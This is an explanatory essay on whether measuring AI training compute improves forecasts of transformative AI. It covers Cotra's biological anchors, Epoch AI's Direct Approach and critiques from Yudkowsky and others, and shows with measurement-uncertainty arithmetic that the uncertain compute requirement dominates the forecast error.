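# Does tracking AI training compute help forecast transformative AI when the compute it needs is uncertain by many orders of magnitude?

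## How compute is used to forecast transformative AI

Compute-based forecasting is a way to estimate when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI whose wide use would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. A forecaster estimates how much computing power, or compute, developers would need to train such a system, then projects when they will have that much, based on how much they use today and how fast that amount is growing. The best-known example is Bio Anchors, a 2020 draft report in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated the compute needed from comparisons with biology.

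Modern AI systems learn through training. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of Cotra's method for lay readers, describes training as trial and error on a massive scale. A speech-recognition model, for example, receives an audio file, guesses the words, and then gets the right answer. It does this millions of times, with small adjustments along the way. Training requires more computation for bigger models and harder tasks. Models trained with more compute also tend to perform better, which is why compute looks like a plausible measure of progress.

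Forecasters predict slightly different kinds of AI. Karnofsky considers systems that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology, while others write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans in all areas. More capable AI would presumably take more compute, which can partly explain why two forecasters give different dates.

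### FLOP and orders of magnitude

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts the operations needed to train the final version of a system, excluding abandoned attempts and side experiments. (Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that collects data on AI development.) The total is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which is a speed. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second for 10^7 seconds, a little under four months, performs 10^22 operations. Ten thousand such chips running for the same time perform 10^26.

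Those are realistic sizes. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run on Epoch AI's list of key findings, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about five thousand times as much.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^26 is three orders of magnitude larger than 10^23. Ten orders of magnitude is a factor of ten billion. Doubling a quantity adds about 0.3 orders of magnitude, tripling it adds about 0.5, and multiplying it by five adds about 0.7.

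Forecasters use this logarithmic, or log, scale partly because compute grows by multiplication. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) reports that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. On a log scale, that growth is a straight line rising 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, whereas an ordinary chart would show a nearly flat line with a spike at the end. The straight line is easy to extend into the future, though doing so may not be justified.

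The other reason to spread probability evenly over exponents is that the exponent is what forecasters don't know. Suppose a forecaster believes only that transformative AI needs between 10^28 and 10^38 FLOP. If she spread her probability evenly over the numbers in that range, 90% of it would land above 10^37, because 90% of the numbers are there, even though she has no evidence that the requirement is that high. An even spread over exponents gives each tenfold range the same chance.

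### Physical and effective compute

Raw operation counts don't reflect that developers keep learning to do more with the same number of operations. For example, a company might train a model in 2024 with 10^25 operations. Two years later, another team with a better design and training procedure might match its performance with 10^24, a tenth as many.

A run's *physical compute* is the number of operations it performs, which was 10^25 for the company and 10^24 for the team. *Algorithmic progress* is the improvement that let the team reach the same performance with less physical compute. *Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a stated reference year. With 2024 as the reference year, the gain by 2026 is a factor of ten, so both runs come to 10^25 effective FLOP, which is consistent with the two models performing alike. If the team had performed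 the full 10^25 operations, its run would have come to 10^26 effective FLOP and presumably produced a better model.

If a task takes a tenth of the operations after two years, the compute it needs falls a little over threefold a year, which is near the bottom of the published range. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models from different years and different tests on one capability scale and estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

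The spread is so wide partly because the gain depends on what one measures. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that image classifiers from 2019 could match a well-known 2012 system with 44 times less training compute, a gain of only about 1.7-fold a year. Scott Alexander's 2026 essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* points to later research in which the apparent speed of progress differs by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. Most of the gain that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) identifies came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the Transformer, and the size of that gain varies with the scale of the training run. No single factor therefore converts physical compute into effective compute. A figure for effective compute means little unless its author says which year it refers to and, ideally, which performance the comparison holds fixed.

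### The formula

Every forecast of this kind needs three quantities, and on a log scale all of them are small, manageable numbers:

- **R**, the requirement: the effective compute needed to train transformative AI, given the algorithms of the reference year. If that is 10^33 FLOP, R is 33.
- **C**, the current level: the effective compute of today's largest training runs, relative to the same reference year. If that is 10^28 FLOP, C is 28.
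- **g**, the growth rate: how many orders of magnitude of effective compute developers add each year.

The distance still to cover is R − C, and developers cover g of it every year. Hence:

years until arrival = (R − C) / g

With R at 33, C at 28 and g at 1, the calculation, which Alexander calls "simple division", gives (33 − 28) / 1, or five years. In this example, transformative AI would need 100,000 times the effective compute of today's largest runs, which would take five years to reach if compute grows tenfold a year.

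The numbers in this example, which later sections also use, are invented but plausible. A run of 5 × 10^26 physical operations, the size of Grok 4's, comes to 10^28 effective FLOP if algorithms have become twenty times as efficient since the reference year. To estimate growth, the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) multiplies three yearly factors: 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to ten, or one order of magnitude a year. It describes this estimate as conservative, but warns that the true rate could be significantly larger or smaller.

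Algorithmic progress should be counted only once in this calculation. The definitions above include it in g and hold R fixed at the compute that the reference year's algorithms would need. Some writers instead count physical compute and let the requirement fall as algorithms improve. If physical compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year and better algorithms lower the requirement by another half, the gap still closes by one order of magnitude a year, and the forecast date is the same. But a forecaster who counts effective compute and also lowers the requirement counts the same progress twice and gets a date that is too early.

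"Arrival" is also shorthand, since the formula only gives the year when someone could carry out a large enough training run. Karnofsky points out that developers also need researchers, experiments and a workable way to give a model huge numbers of tries at the task, any of which could take longer to get than the compute. Transformative AI could instead come earlier if someone finds a method that needs much less compute than brute-force training. The formula assumes that g is constant, but growth may slow if money or electricity runs short, or speed up if AI takes over more of AI research.

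### Who measures compute

Most public figures for C and g come from Epoch AI, whose database covers more than 3,200 machine-learning systems going back to 1950. Developers often don't report training compute, so Epoch's staff estimate it, either from a model's design and the amount of training data or from the hardware and the length of the run. They also track the supply of compute. According to the November 2026 update of Epoch's trends page, the combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, and the largest known AI data center is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate from the same month that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Developers have begun to release some figures themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements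 for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how the company divides up its compute, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the training compute behind its Claude models have typically been too high.

### The dispute

These measurements cover C and g. Nobody can measure R in the same way, because nobody has yet trained a transformative system, and estimates of it are extremely wide. In a 2022 post titled *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, Matthew Barnett noted that Cotra gave non-negligible probability to requirements from 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP, a range of more than twenty orders of magnitude. Barnett praised the report, but it left him with much the same view he had held before 2020, that AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away. He also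 objected that Cotra had used single best guesses for hardware prices, algorithmic progress and spending, and argued that ranges that reflected the actual uncertainty would widen the forecast further.

The case against compute tracking can be made even with a much narrower range of requirements than Cotra's. Suppose the requirement in the invented example, instead of being fixed at 10^33, is spread evenly on a log scale from 10^28 to 10^38. With C at 28 and g at 1, transformative AI is then equally likely to arrive in any of the next ten years. Now suppose that analysts use satellite photographs, chip shipments and company accounts to estimate today's largest training run to within a factor of two. A factor of two is 0.3 orders of magnitude, while the requirement is uncertain by ten. On this view, tracking makes C more precise but leaves the uncertainty about the requirement, so the forecast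 still spans about ten years.

That objection mixes three questions that need separate answers. The first is whether it matters to the forecast if today's largest runs stand at 10^28 effective FLOP or at twice that. The second is whether it matters if effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year or by one and a half. The third is whether evidence can narrow the range for R to less than ten orders of magnitude. Such evidence could include the absence of transformative AI at the compute levels developers have already reached, or the abilities of the systems they have trained so far.

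## Writing down how much compute might be needed

A forecaster who doesn't know how much compute is needed can still write down how likely each possible value seems. This is called a requirement distribution. The even spread in the invented example is the simplest kind. Published distributions are more complicated. They start from a quantity that can be roughly estimated, such as how much computation a human brain does, and multiply it by several others, each with its own range, to estimate the compute for a training run. Multiplying the quantities compounds their uncertainty. If three independent inputs are each uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, their product is uncertain by a factor of about fifty either way.

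*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Bio Anchors; Cotra, 2020) uses six comparisons with biology to estimate how much training compute transformative AI (TAI) would require with 2020 algorithms. Each comparison gives a range, and Cotra weights the six by how plausible she finds them.

### The six anchors

The *lifetime anchor* compares training a model with growing up. Cotra's central estimate is that a human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. Someone reaches peak productivity after about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, which makes 10^24 operations. That was about ten times the compute used to train AlphaStar, a StarCraft-playing system and the largest training run of 2019. But AI systems learn much less efficiently than children. GPT-3 trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes. So she raises the estimate by three orders of magnitude, a choice she calls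 somewhat arbitrary. She then raises it further, to 10^28, because nobody had built transformative AI with the smallest amounts of compute. She gives this anchor a weight of only 5% because, she argues, some rich company would probably have paid for such a run already if it were right.

Three *neural network anchors* start from the size of the brain instead. They assume a model that performs 10^16 operations for each second of its own experience, ten times her figure for the brain, and that has about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The compute needed to train it is then

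training compute = F × H × n

where F is the number of operations per second of experience, H is the horizon length in seconds, and n is the number of training examples. Horizon length is how much experience the model must go through before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better. For predicting the next word, that is about a second. For running a company it might be years. Bigger models need more examples, and Cotra estimates from existing systems that n grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.8.

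Her small example is a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person can. The horizon is about an hour, or 3,600 seconds. If the model is somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain, with F at 10^11 and 3 × 10^9 parameters, it needs about 6 × 10^10 examples. Multiplying the horizon, F and the number of examples gives 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020.

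She was least sure about the horizon for a transformative model. Such a model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Natural selection shaped that ability over generations that lasted months or years, so training might need feedback over similar periods. But a shorter horizon may be enough, because human raters can judge a step without waiting years for its consequences, and a model that has learned short steps of reasoning may be able to chain them together. OpenAI's Dota bot had a horizon of only two minutes but won games that lasted about 20 minutes. She therefore splits the possibilities into short, medium and long horizons, with medians of about 32 seconds, nine hours and one year. The resulting compute estimates are 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 10^38 FLOP, and she gives them weights of 20%, 30% and 15%.

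The *genome anchor* keeps the long horizon but gives the model far fewer parameters, about 7.5 × 10^8, one for each byte of information in the human genome. The reasoning is that evolution searched over compact genomes that build large brains, which is a much smaller search than one over the brains themselves. This gives a median of 3 × 10^33. Cotra objects that a mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, so on this view the game-learning model should have cost only a little over $2 million to train, yet nobody had managed to build one. She gives this anchor a weight of 10%.

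Finally, the *evolution anchor* adds up the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. She assumes about 10^16 seconds of evolution, with 10^21 animals alive at any one time, each computing roughly as much as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10^4 operations a second. Multiplying these gives 10^41 operations. She gives this anchor 10% too, and the last 10% to the possibility that even this much compute would not be enough, in which case she assumes that transformative AI won't arrive this century.

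| Anchor | Central estimate (FLOP) | Where the spread comes from | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | Standard deviation of about 5 orders of magnitude, with a longer tail upwards | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | Model size, data needs, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | Parameter count up to 3 orders of magnitude either way, horizon of 1 to 32 years | 10% |
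| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | Model size, data needs, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | Model size, data needs, horizon of up to 32 years | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | Standard deviation of about 5 orders of magnitude, with a longer tail downwards | 10% |
| None of these | no estimate | | 10% |

### Why the combined range is so wide

Much of the spread in the estimates comes from within single anchors. Model size enters the neural network calculation twice, because a bigger model performs more operations per second and also needs more examples. An error of one order of magnitude in size therefore becomes an error of nearly two in training compute. Cotra allows about three orders of magnitude either way for how a transformative model might compare with the brain, which alone moves the compute estimate by more than five orders of magnitude in each direction.

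The effective horizon is nearly as uncertain. In one simple model, Cotra assumes that a fixed fraction of the training data goes to the shortest skills, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on up to skills that take decades to play out. If the fraction is 80%, the effective horizon is 15 minutes. If it is 20%, the horizon is 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long. Nobody knew which was closer to the truth, and Cotra reports that differing intuitions about this were an important source of disagreement among the people she had talked to.

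She combines the anchors by multiplying each distribution by its weight and adding the results. The lifetime anchor, for example, has a weight of 5% and half its probability below 10^28, so it adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance that the requirement is below 10^28. The lower tail of the short-horizon anchor adds some more. The three anchors with the lowest compute estimates have 35% of the total weight and the medium-horizon anchor has another 30%, so the overall median is close to the medium-horizon estimate.

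A weighted average of the six exponents would have given almost the same central figure, about 34.6, but it would have hidden the disagreement between the anchors, which the mixture preserves. The anchors' central estimates run from 10^28 to 10^41, and each has its own spread. At the low end, Cotra rules out anything below AlphaStar's 10^23 and discounts values up to 10^27. At the high end, the evolution anchor has a tail that extends well beyond 10^41. As a result, the distribution covers the range that Barnett described, from about 10^24 to 10^50. Its upper end is less informative than it looks, because Cotra had to put the "none of these" share somewhere on the chart and says she chose the place arbitrarily.

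Cotra acknowledges that the weights are also judgments. She puts 80% on the long-horizon anchor's compute, or less, being enough, but says she could understand someone who put it closer to a third. That person's median estimate of the compute needed would be several orders of magnitude higher.

### Doubts about the evolution anchor

The evolution anchor has drawn the most varied corrections, partly because some people use it as a ceiling on the requirement. Nuño Sempere pointed out in 2022 that it counts the computation in animals' brains but leaves out the environment, which would also have to be simulated to rerun evolution on a computer. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects this and other criticisms, along with their sizes. Sempere roughly estimated that the environment would add between 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP, or more,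 which is negligible next to the anchor's 10^41. But another critic got 10^60 for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule. Ege Erdil got 10^45 by converting the energy that the Earth has received from the sun into operations at the best efficiency physics allows. Erdil also suggested adding up to six orders of magnitude for a selection effect. Only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone on them to make the estimate, so intelligence may have taken unusually little compute to evolve on Earth. Marius Hobbhahn argued in the other direction, that evolution is an inefficient way to search, and would have cut the anchor's weight to 3%.

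Ahuja and Schmidt made their own estimate by keeping Erdil's figure for sunlight but replacing the physical limit with the efficiency of a human body. This gave 2 × 10^40 FLOP, or 6 × 10^40 with the efficiency of a human brain. They regard both figures as upper bounds. They had first hoped to work out the simplest environment in which intelligence could evolve. After about 15 hours on the question, they concluded that the answer would rest on speculation about evolution's requirements, which would defeat the purpose of an anchor based on what evolution actually needed.

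Their preferred figure is a fifth of Cotra's, or 0.7 orders of magnitude lower, which is a small difference next to a set of alternatives that runs up to 10^60. The choice of figure also matters little for forecasts of the next decade or two. Moving the evolution anchor from 10^41 to 10^45 or even 10^60 changes the late part of the forecast but barely changes the chance of a requirement below, say, 10^33. A second-hand figure for the anchor is still worth checking against Cotra's text, since Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives it as 10^45, four orders of magnitude too high.

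### A requirement without biology

In 2023 Epoch AI published a forecast that replaces the biological comparisons with a measurement of how language models improve. It uses the Direct Approach, which Barnett, Cotra's critic, had developed with Tamay Besiroglu. This method estimates how much compute a developer would need to train a model whose scientific writing an expert can't tell from a human scientist's.

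Language models learn to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Their average prediction error, the loss, falls as developers add parameters and training data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula, or scaling law, to this improvement:

L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because human writing isn't fully predictable. The gap between L and E therefore measures how far the model's writing is from human writing. It is also roughly how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge trying to work out whether the model or a person wrote a passage. If the gap halves, the judge needs twice as much text.

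Two more inputs turn this into a compute requirement. The first is how much text the model must be able to produce before an expert can tell that a machine wrote it. Epoch AI polled its own staff, using the length of a typical scientific paper (about 5,600 tokens) as a guide, and got an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The second is how much more text a person needs than an ideal judge to tell the difference. The staff's median answer was 53 times as much, and the middle 70% of the distribution runs from about 10 to 290 times. Epoch AI calls this perhaps the most subjective number in the model, because nobody had good data on how quickly trained readers can spot machine-written text.

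Neither range covers much more than two orders of magnitude, which is less than Cotra's, but the scaling law widens both when they are converted into compute. If a developer balances parameters and data in the best way, the gap shrinks only as compute to the power 0.15, so halving it takes about 90 times as much compute, and cutting it to a tenth takes about three million times as much. The polled range for the length of text, a factor of 111, therefore becomes 13 orders of magnitude of compute, and the range for the judge's slowness, a factor of 30, becomes nearly ten orders of magnitude. Measuring the scaling law better would help a little, since its exponents are uncertain too, but most of the width comes from two questions about human readers that Epoch AI answered with a poll.

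Epoch AI regards the result as a soft upper bound, because someone may find a way to automate research that takes less compute than imitating scientists' writing to this standard. It therefore scales the requirements down. After correcting for the fact that transformative AI hadn't arrived yet, it multiplies the number of orders of magnitude between each requirement and 10^25 by five sevenths, so 10^32 becomes 10^30 and 10^39 becomes 10^35. Epoch AI's model combines these requirements with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms, and gives a median arrival date of 2029, but its 80% range runs from 2025 to 2084.

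Having two such different methods is somewhat reassuring, and the Direct Approach does not depend on how many operations a brain performs. But it makes the large assumption that a model able to write papers that pass for real ones could also do transformative research. Both methods give wide ranges because a few people had to guess at something nobody had measured.

### Whether such a range means anything

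Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since around 2000, thought a range like Cotra's was a reason to give up on the method. He makes the case in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) through an imaginary dialogue with past forecasters and with Open Philanthropy, the funder that had asked for her report. He tells the funder that it should have gone beyond admitting uncertainty and concluded that there was "enough uncertainty and potential error that we should throw out this whole deal".

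His best evidence is a 1988 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated from studies of the retina that a human brain performs about 10^13 operations a second. Moravec projected that supercomputers would reach this speed around 2010 and expected strong AI at about the same time. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive with them. In the terms of the formula, Moravec had good values for the current level and the growth rate, but his date for strong AI was wrong because he had a bad value for the requirement.

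Yudkowsky thinks every biological estimate of the compute AI needs will fail for the same reason, which is that computers use computation differently from brains. Similarly, a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI will arrive when a computer can draw 20 watts. How much compute AI needs depends on how much its designers know, and he sees no way to graph that knowledge. Averaging several anchors doesn't help either if none of them is related to how people will actually build the system.

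The imaginary funder reasonably replies that the calculation might at least give a soft upper bound. If brute-force training on that scale would work, then by the time someone can afford it, either that method or a cheaper one will be available. Yudkowsky answers that it might not work at all. He suspected that GPT-type models would stop improving at about the level he expected GPT-4 to reach. The funder objects that if the estimate is predictably too high, as Yudkowsky also claims, it must be a usable upper bound. Yudkowsky grants that this objection has some merit, but maintains that the method provides very little information about dates. Separately, he argues that Cotra's dates look too late given his own view of AI, which doesn't depend on the method.

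Alexander agrees with Yudkowsky that the dates were too late, though he attributes the error to the growth rates. But he thinks nothing so far counts as the change of paradigm Yudkowsky expected. Models of broadly the same kind kept improving as developers added compute.

Karnofsky had already defended a more modest use of the report in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He accepts most of the criticisms he has heard. The calculation assumes that developers would train one enormous model by blind trial and error, which he thinks unlikely, and it leaves out other bottlenecks and breakthroughs. He therefore uses the report to work out which probabilities would be hard to defend. He doesn't treat it like a climate model, which includes every major factor and produces a best guess.

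The report projects that by 2060 developers will be able to afford training runs about as large as anyone has suggested transformative AI would need, and they will have had 40 years to solve the other problems. Karnofsky therefore puts the chance of transformative AI by then at about 50%. He could sympathize with an estimate of 25% or 75%, but not with one outside that range. By 2100 developers could afford to repeat all the computation in evolution, and he puts the chance at two thirds, with limits of one third and 90%. For 2036 he says at least 10% and finds it hard to see how anyone could defend more than 50%. These bounds are very loose, but they rule out the view that transformative AI is too remote to think about, which is the view he most wanted to test.

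The argument resumed in 2026, when Alexander reviewed the report's record. He observed that its highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so a forecaster who kept only the medium-horizon anchor would get nearly the same dates. One critic replied that this is no defense, comparing it to an economic forecast whose worst case assumes the Second Coming and whose best case assumes gifts of technology from aliens. Rough estimation works well when every input is off by a factor of two or so, since five such errors usually leave the answer within a factor of five. It fails when one input has no connection to the question. Nearly all the computation in the evolution anchor takes place in nematodes, and the critic doubted that this computation has any bearing on how humans became intelligent.

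This is a stronger objection to using the evolution anchor as a central estimate than to using it as a ceiling. If rerunning evolution would produce intelligence, then the more computation it wastes on worms, the more likely the ceiling is to exceed the compute needed. The ceiling could still be wrong if the calculation leaves out a large amount of computation, which is Sempere's objection, or if the brute-force method would never work, which is the possibility Yudkowsky raises.

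Another participant in the 2026 discussion, an analyst, saw some value in Bio Anchors as a private exercise but thought it a mistake to publish an estimate that needed so many caveats. The analyst had faced a similar decision in 2015, when writing a report on the size of the 2025 market for carbon-fiber composites in cars. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed by more than three orders of magnitude, so the analyst explained this in the introduction, gave no estimate, and offered readers a flowchart of how the market might develop and how to respond in each case.

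The example seems to be a strong argument against publishing, because three orders of magnitude is a narrow range for this subject. But a company that doesn't know the size of a market can often wait and see which branch of the flowchart comes true, while a funder or government deciding now whether to prepare for transformative AI has to act on some view of how soon it might come. Yudkowsky himself acknowledges that people's plans imply probabilities, whether or not they write them down. The analyst is right to withhold a single number, because people would tend to trust a median year drawn from a range of 20 orders of magnitude more than they should. The range and the reasons for it are still worth having, and Karnofsky's bounds are fairly similar to the flowchart.

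### Why a wide range makes early arrival more likely

Greater uncertainty about how much compute transformative AI needs can make its early arrival more likely. In the invented example, effective compute stands at 10^28 and grows by one order of magnitude a year. A forecaster who is sure that the requirement lies between 10^32 and 10^34 gives transformative AI no chance of arriving in the next four years. Suppose she then admits that she knows less than she thought and spreads her probability evenly across the orders of magnitude from 10^28 to 10^38. Her median is still five years away, but the chance of arrival within four years has risen from zero to 40%. People often take uncertainty about a forecast as a reason to expect the event later, or not to worry about it yet, a mistake Alexander calls the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy.

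Widening the range doesn't always have this effect. If she stretched it only at the top, so that it ran from 10^28 to 10^48, the chance of arrival within four years would be 20% and the median would move out to ten years. The effect depends on where she puts the added probability. She needs a reason for that choice, and knowing that she might be wrong isn't a reason to put it all at the top.

Yudkowsky makes the same point through a character named Humbali, who insists that anyone unsure of a short forecast should move towards a longer and more spread-out one, because he thinks spreading probability over more years is more humble. Yudkowsky asks him to consider a forecast with a median 50,000 years away. That forecast is far more spread out than Humbali's own, but it implies about a 99% chance that human-level AI won't arrive in the next thousand years, which even Humbali finds overconfident.

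This is also why the outer anchors matter, even though their effects on the median cancel out. *Biological Anchors*, an earlier essay by Alexander, reports Cotra's main results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The 10% chance by 2031 comes mostly from the possibility that a low-compute anchor is right. A forecaster who used only the middle anchor could still have said 2052, but could have said much less about the chance of having only a decade to prepare.

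### Reference years and upper bounds

These distributions are easy to misread because they assume the algorithms of different years. Cotra's requirements assume those of 2020, and Epoch AI's assume those of 2023. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, three years of progress reduce a requirement by a factor of 216, or 2.3 orders of magnitude. A requirement of 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms is then equivalent to about 5 × 10^31 with 2023 algorithms, a difference that a reader could mistake for a disagreement. If compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, the mismatch also shifts the forecast date by more than two years. Similarly, comparing the raw operation count of a current training run with Cotra's distribution leaves out all the algorithmic progress since 2020 and gives a date that is too late.

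The other mistake is to treat an upper bound as a central estimate. Suppose that in the invented example someone shows that 10^38 effective FLOP would almost certainly be enough. Compute reaches that level in ten years, so transformative AI will probably arrive by then. But if the forecaster centers her distribution on 10^38, she puts half of her probability after that date. Cotra knowingly came close to making this mistake. She could think of several ways to improve on natural selection, such as using smaller populations and clearer tests of fitness, but still centered the evolution anchor on her full estimate of evolution's computation. She did this partly for simplicity and partly because she might have left out computation that would raise the estimate, such as whatever came before true neurons.

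The opposite error is to treat a soft upper bound as a hard one. The evolution anchor and the Direct Approach both describe methods that should work if a developer had enough compute, but nobody has tried either, and Cotra gives a 10% probability that even evolution's compute would not be enough.

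## Working out what an exact figure for today's compute is worth

In a comment published on 24 February 2022, Barnett said that Cotra's Bio Anchors report had left his own forecast dates almost unchanged. He doubted that it should reduce anyone else's uncertainty by much, even if they came to it with no particular view. He granted that it was a good answer to people who think AI is centuries away, but few of the people he had talked to thought that. He did not claim that compute tracking is uninformative, though his comment looks like the obvious source for that view.

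This complaint is about the whole model, mostly its growth rates. Karnofsky replied the following month in *Replies to Ancient Tweets* on his blog, Cold Takes, and he too argued mainly about how fast hardware would improve. Neither of them discussed whether forecasters needed a more accurate figure for the compute already in use.

A model can fail to narrow someone's dates even if a better measurement of one of its inputs would help. A critic who thinks analysts are wasting their time counting chips therefore needs a separate argument, which might go like this:

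1. The date of arrival depends on the distance between the compute requirement and the current level, divided by the growth rate.
2. The requirement is uncertain by ten or more orders of magnitude.
3. Better tracking improves the figure for the current level by an order of magnitude or so at most.
4. When two independent uncertainties combine, the larger one accounts for nearly all of the total.
5. Therefore, better tracking leaves the forecast about as uncertain as it was.

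### Checking the premises

The first premise is just the formula for the arrival date. A very wide requirement range also has good support. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Cotra put the width of her distribution at about 22 orders of magnitude. She thought considerations outside the model added considerable uncertainty, but less than the model already contained. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues credit compute-based models with using measurable quantities such as transistors and dollars, but warn that modest changes to the biological inputs can move the forecast by decades.

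Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* labels each training compute figure by how far off it might be. "Confident" figures are accurate to within a factor of three (about 0.5 orders of magnitude), "Likely" ones to within a factor of ten (1 order), and "Speculative" ones to within a factor of 30 (about 1.5 orders). Making a "Likely" figure accurate to within a factor of two would remove about 0.7 orders of magnitude of possible error in either direction, which is a real improvement but a small one next to ten or 22 orders of magnitude.

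The fourth premise comes from the ordinary theory of measurement. *A Beginner's Guide to Uncertainty of Measurement* (Bell, 1999), written for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, explains it with a piece of string about five meters long, which someone measures ten times with a tape. The tape's calibration contributes an uncertainty of 2.5 mm, reading it to the nearest millimeter contributes 0.3 mm, and small differences between the ten attempts contribute 0.7 mm. A few slight bends in the string that nobody can quite remove contribute 5.8 mm.

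The total uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squares of these numbers, or about 6.4 mm. Squaring makes the large numbers count for far more than the small ones. A tape with perfectly fine markings would eliminate the 0.3 mm but reduce the total by less than a hundredth of a millimeter, while pulling the string straight would reduce the total to 2.6 mm. Eurachem/CITAC's *Quantifying Uncertainty in Analytical Measurement* (2012), a guide for chemists, therefore recommends that laboratories concentrate on the largest sources of uncertainty, because they account for almost all of the total.

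### The arithmetic

The same rule applies to the forecast. The arrival time is (R − C) / g, so if the errors in R and C are independent and g is known,

spread in arrival time = √(s² + d²) / g

where s is the spread of the requirement and d is the error in the current level, both in orders of magnitude. "Spread" here means the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average. For a range in which every value is equally likely, Bell gives it as half the width divided by the square root of three.

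In the invented example, the requirement lies anywhere between 10^28 and 10^38. Half the width of that range is 5 orders of magnitude, so s is 5 / 1.73, or 2.89. Compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, so if the forecaster knew today's level exactly, the spread in arrival time would be 2.89 years. If her figure for today's level has an error of a factor of two, d is 0.3. The squares of s and d are 8.33 and 0.09, and the spread becomes 2.90 years, an increase of less than six days.

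The table repeats the calculation for larger errors and narrower ranges. All the entries are in years.

| Width of the requirement range | Level known exactly | Off by a factor of 2 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 orders of magnitude | 2.89 | 2.90 | 2.93 | 3.06 | 3.24 |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 1.44 | 1.47 | 1.52 | 1.76 | 2.07 |
| 2 orders of magnitude | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 1.15 | 1.59 |

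These figures somewhat favor compute tracking. They treat each factor as a standard deviation, so the estimate is often off by more than that factor. If a factor of two were instead the largest possible error, and every error up to that limit were equally likely, d would be only 0.17.

The argument clearly succeeds when the compute requirement has a range of ten orders of magnitude. Even a tenfold error in the estimate of today's compute adds only two months to a forecast spread of nearly three years. If the requirement were spread evenly over 22 orders of magnitude, the same error would add about one month to a spread of more than six years. The forecaster would gain much more by working on the requirement. Cutting its range from ten orders of magnitude to nine would narrow the forecast by about 0.29 years, some 18 times as much as eliminating a factor-of-two error in the estimate of today's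 compute.

If the range for the compute requirement spans only two orders of magnitude, the argument mostly fails. An error of a factor of two in the figure for today's compute then widens the forecast by 13%, and a tenfold error doubles its width. As a rule of thumb, an error widens the forecast by at least 10% when the range for the requirement is less than about 7.5 times as wide as the error. That threshold is about 7.5 orders of magnitude for a tenfold error and about 2.3 for a factor of two. Neither Cotra's range nor the Direct Approach's is close to that narrow.

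If the target is known, the level matters a great deal. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, illustrates this with a forecast of task length rather than compute. METR measures tasks by how long they take a human expert, and estimates the length at which AI agents succeed half the time. It found that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years. Extending the trend gives a date when agents will manage tasks that take a person a week. The target is a week by definition, so s is zero and the formula reduces to d / g. METR calculated that a tenfold error in its measurements would shift the arrival date by about two years, since a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings of seven months each.

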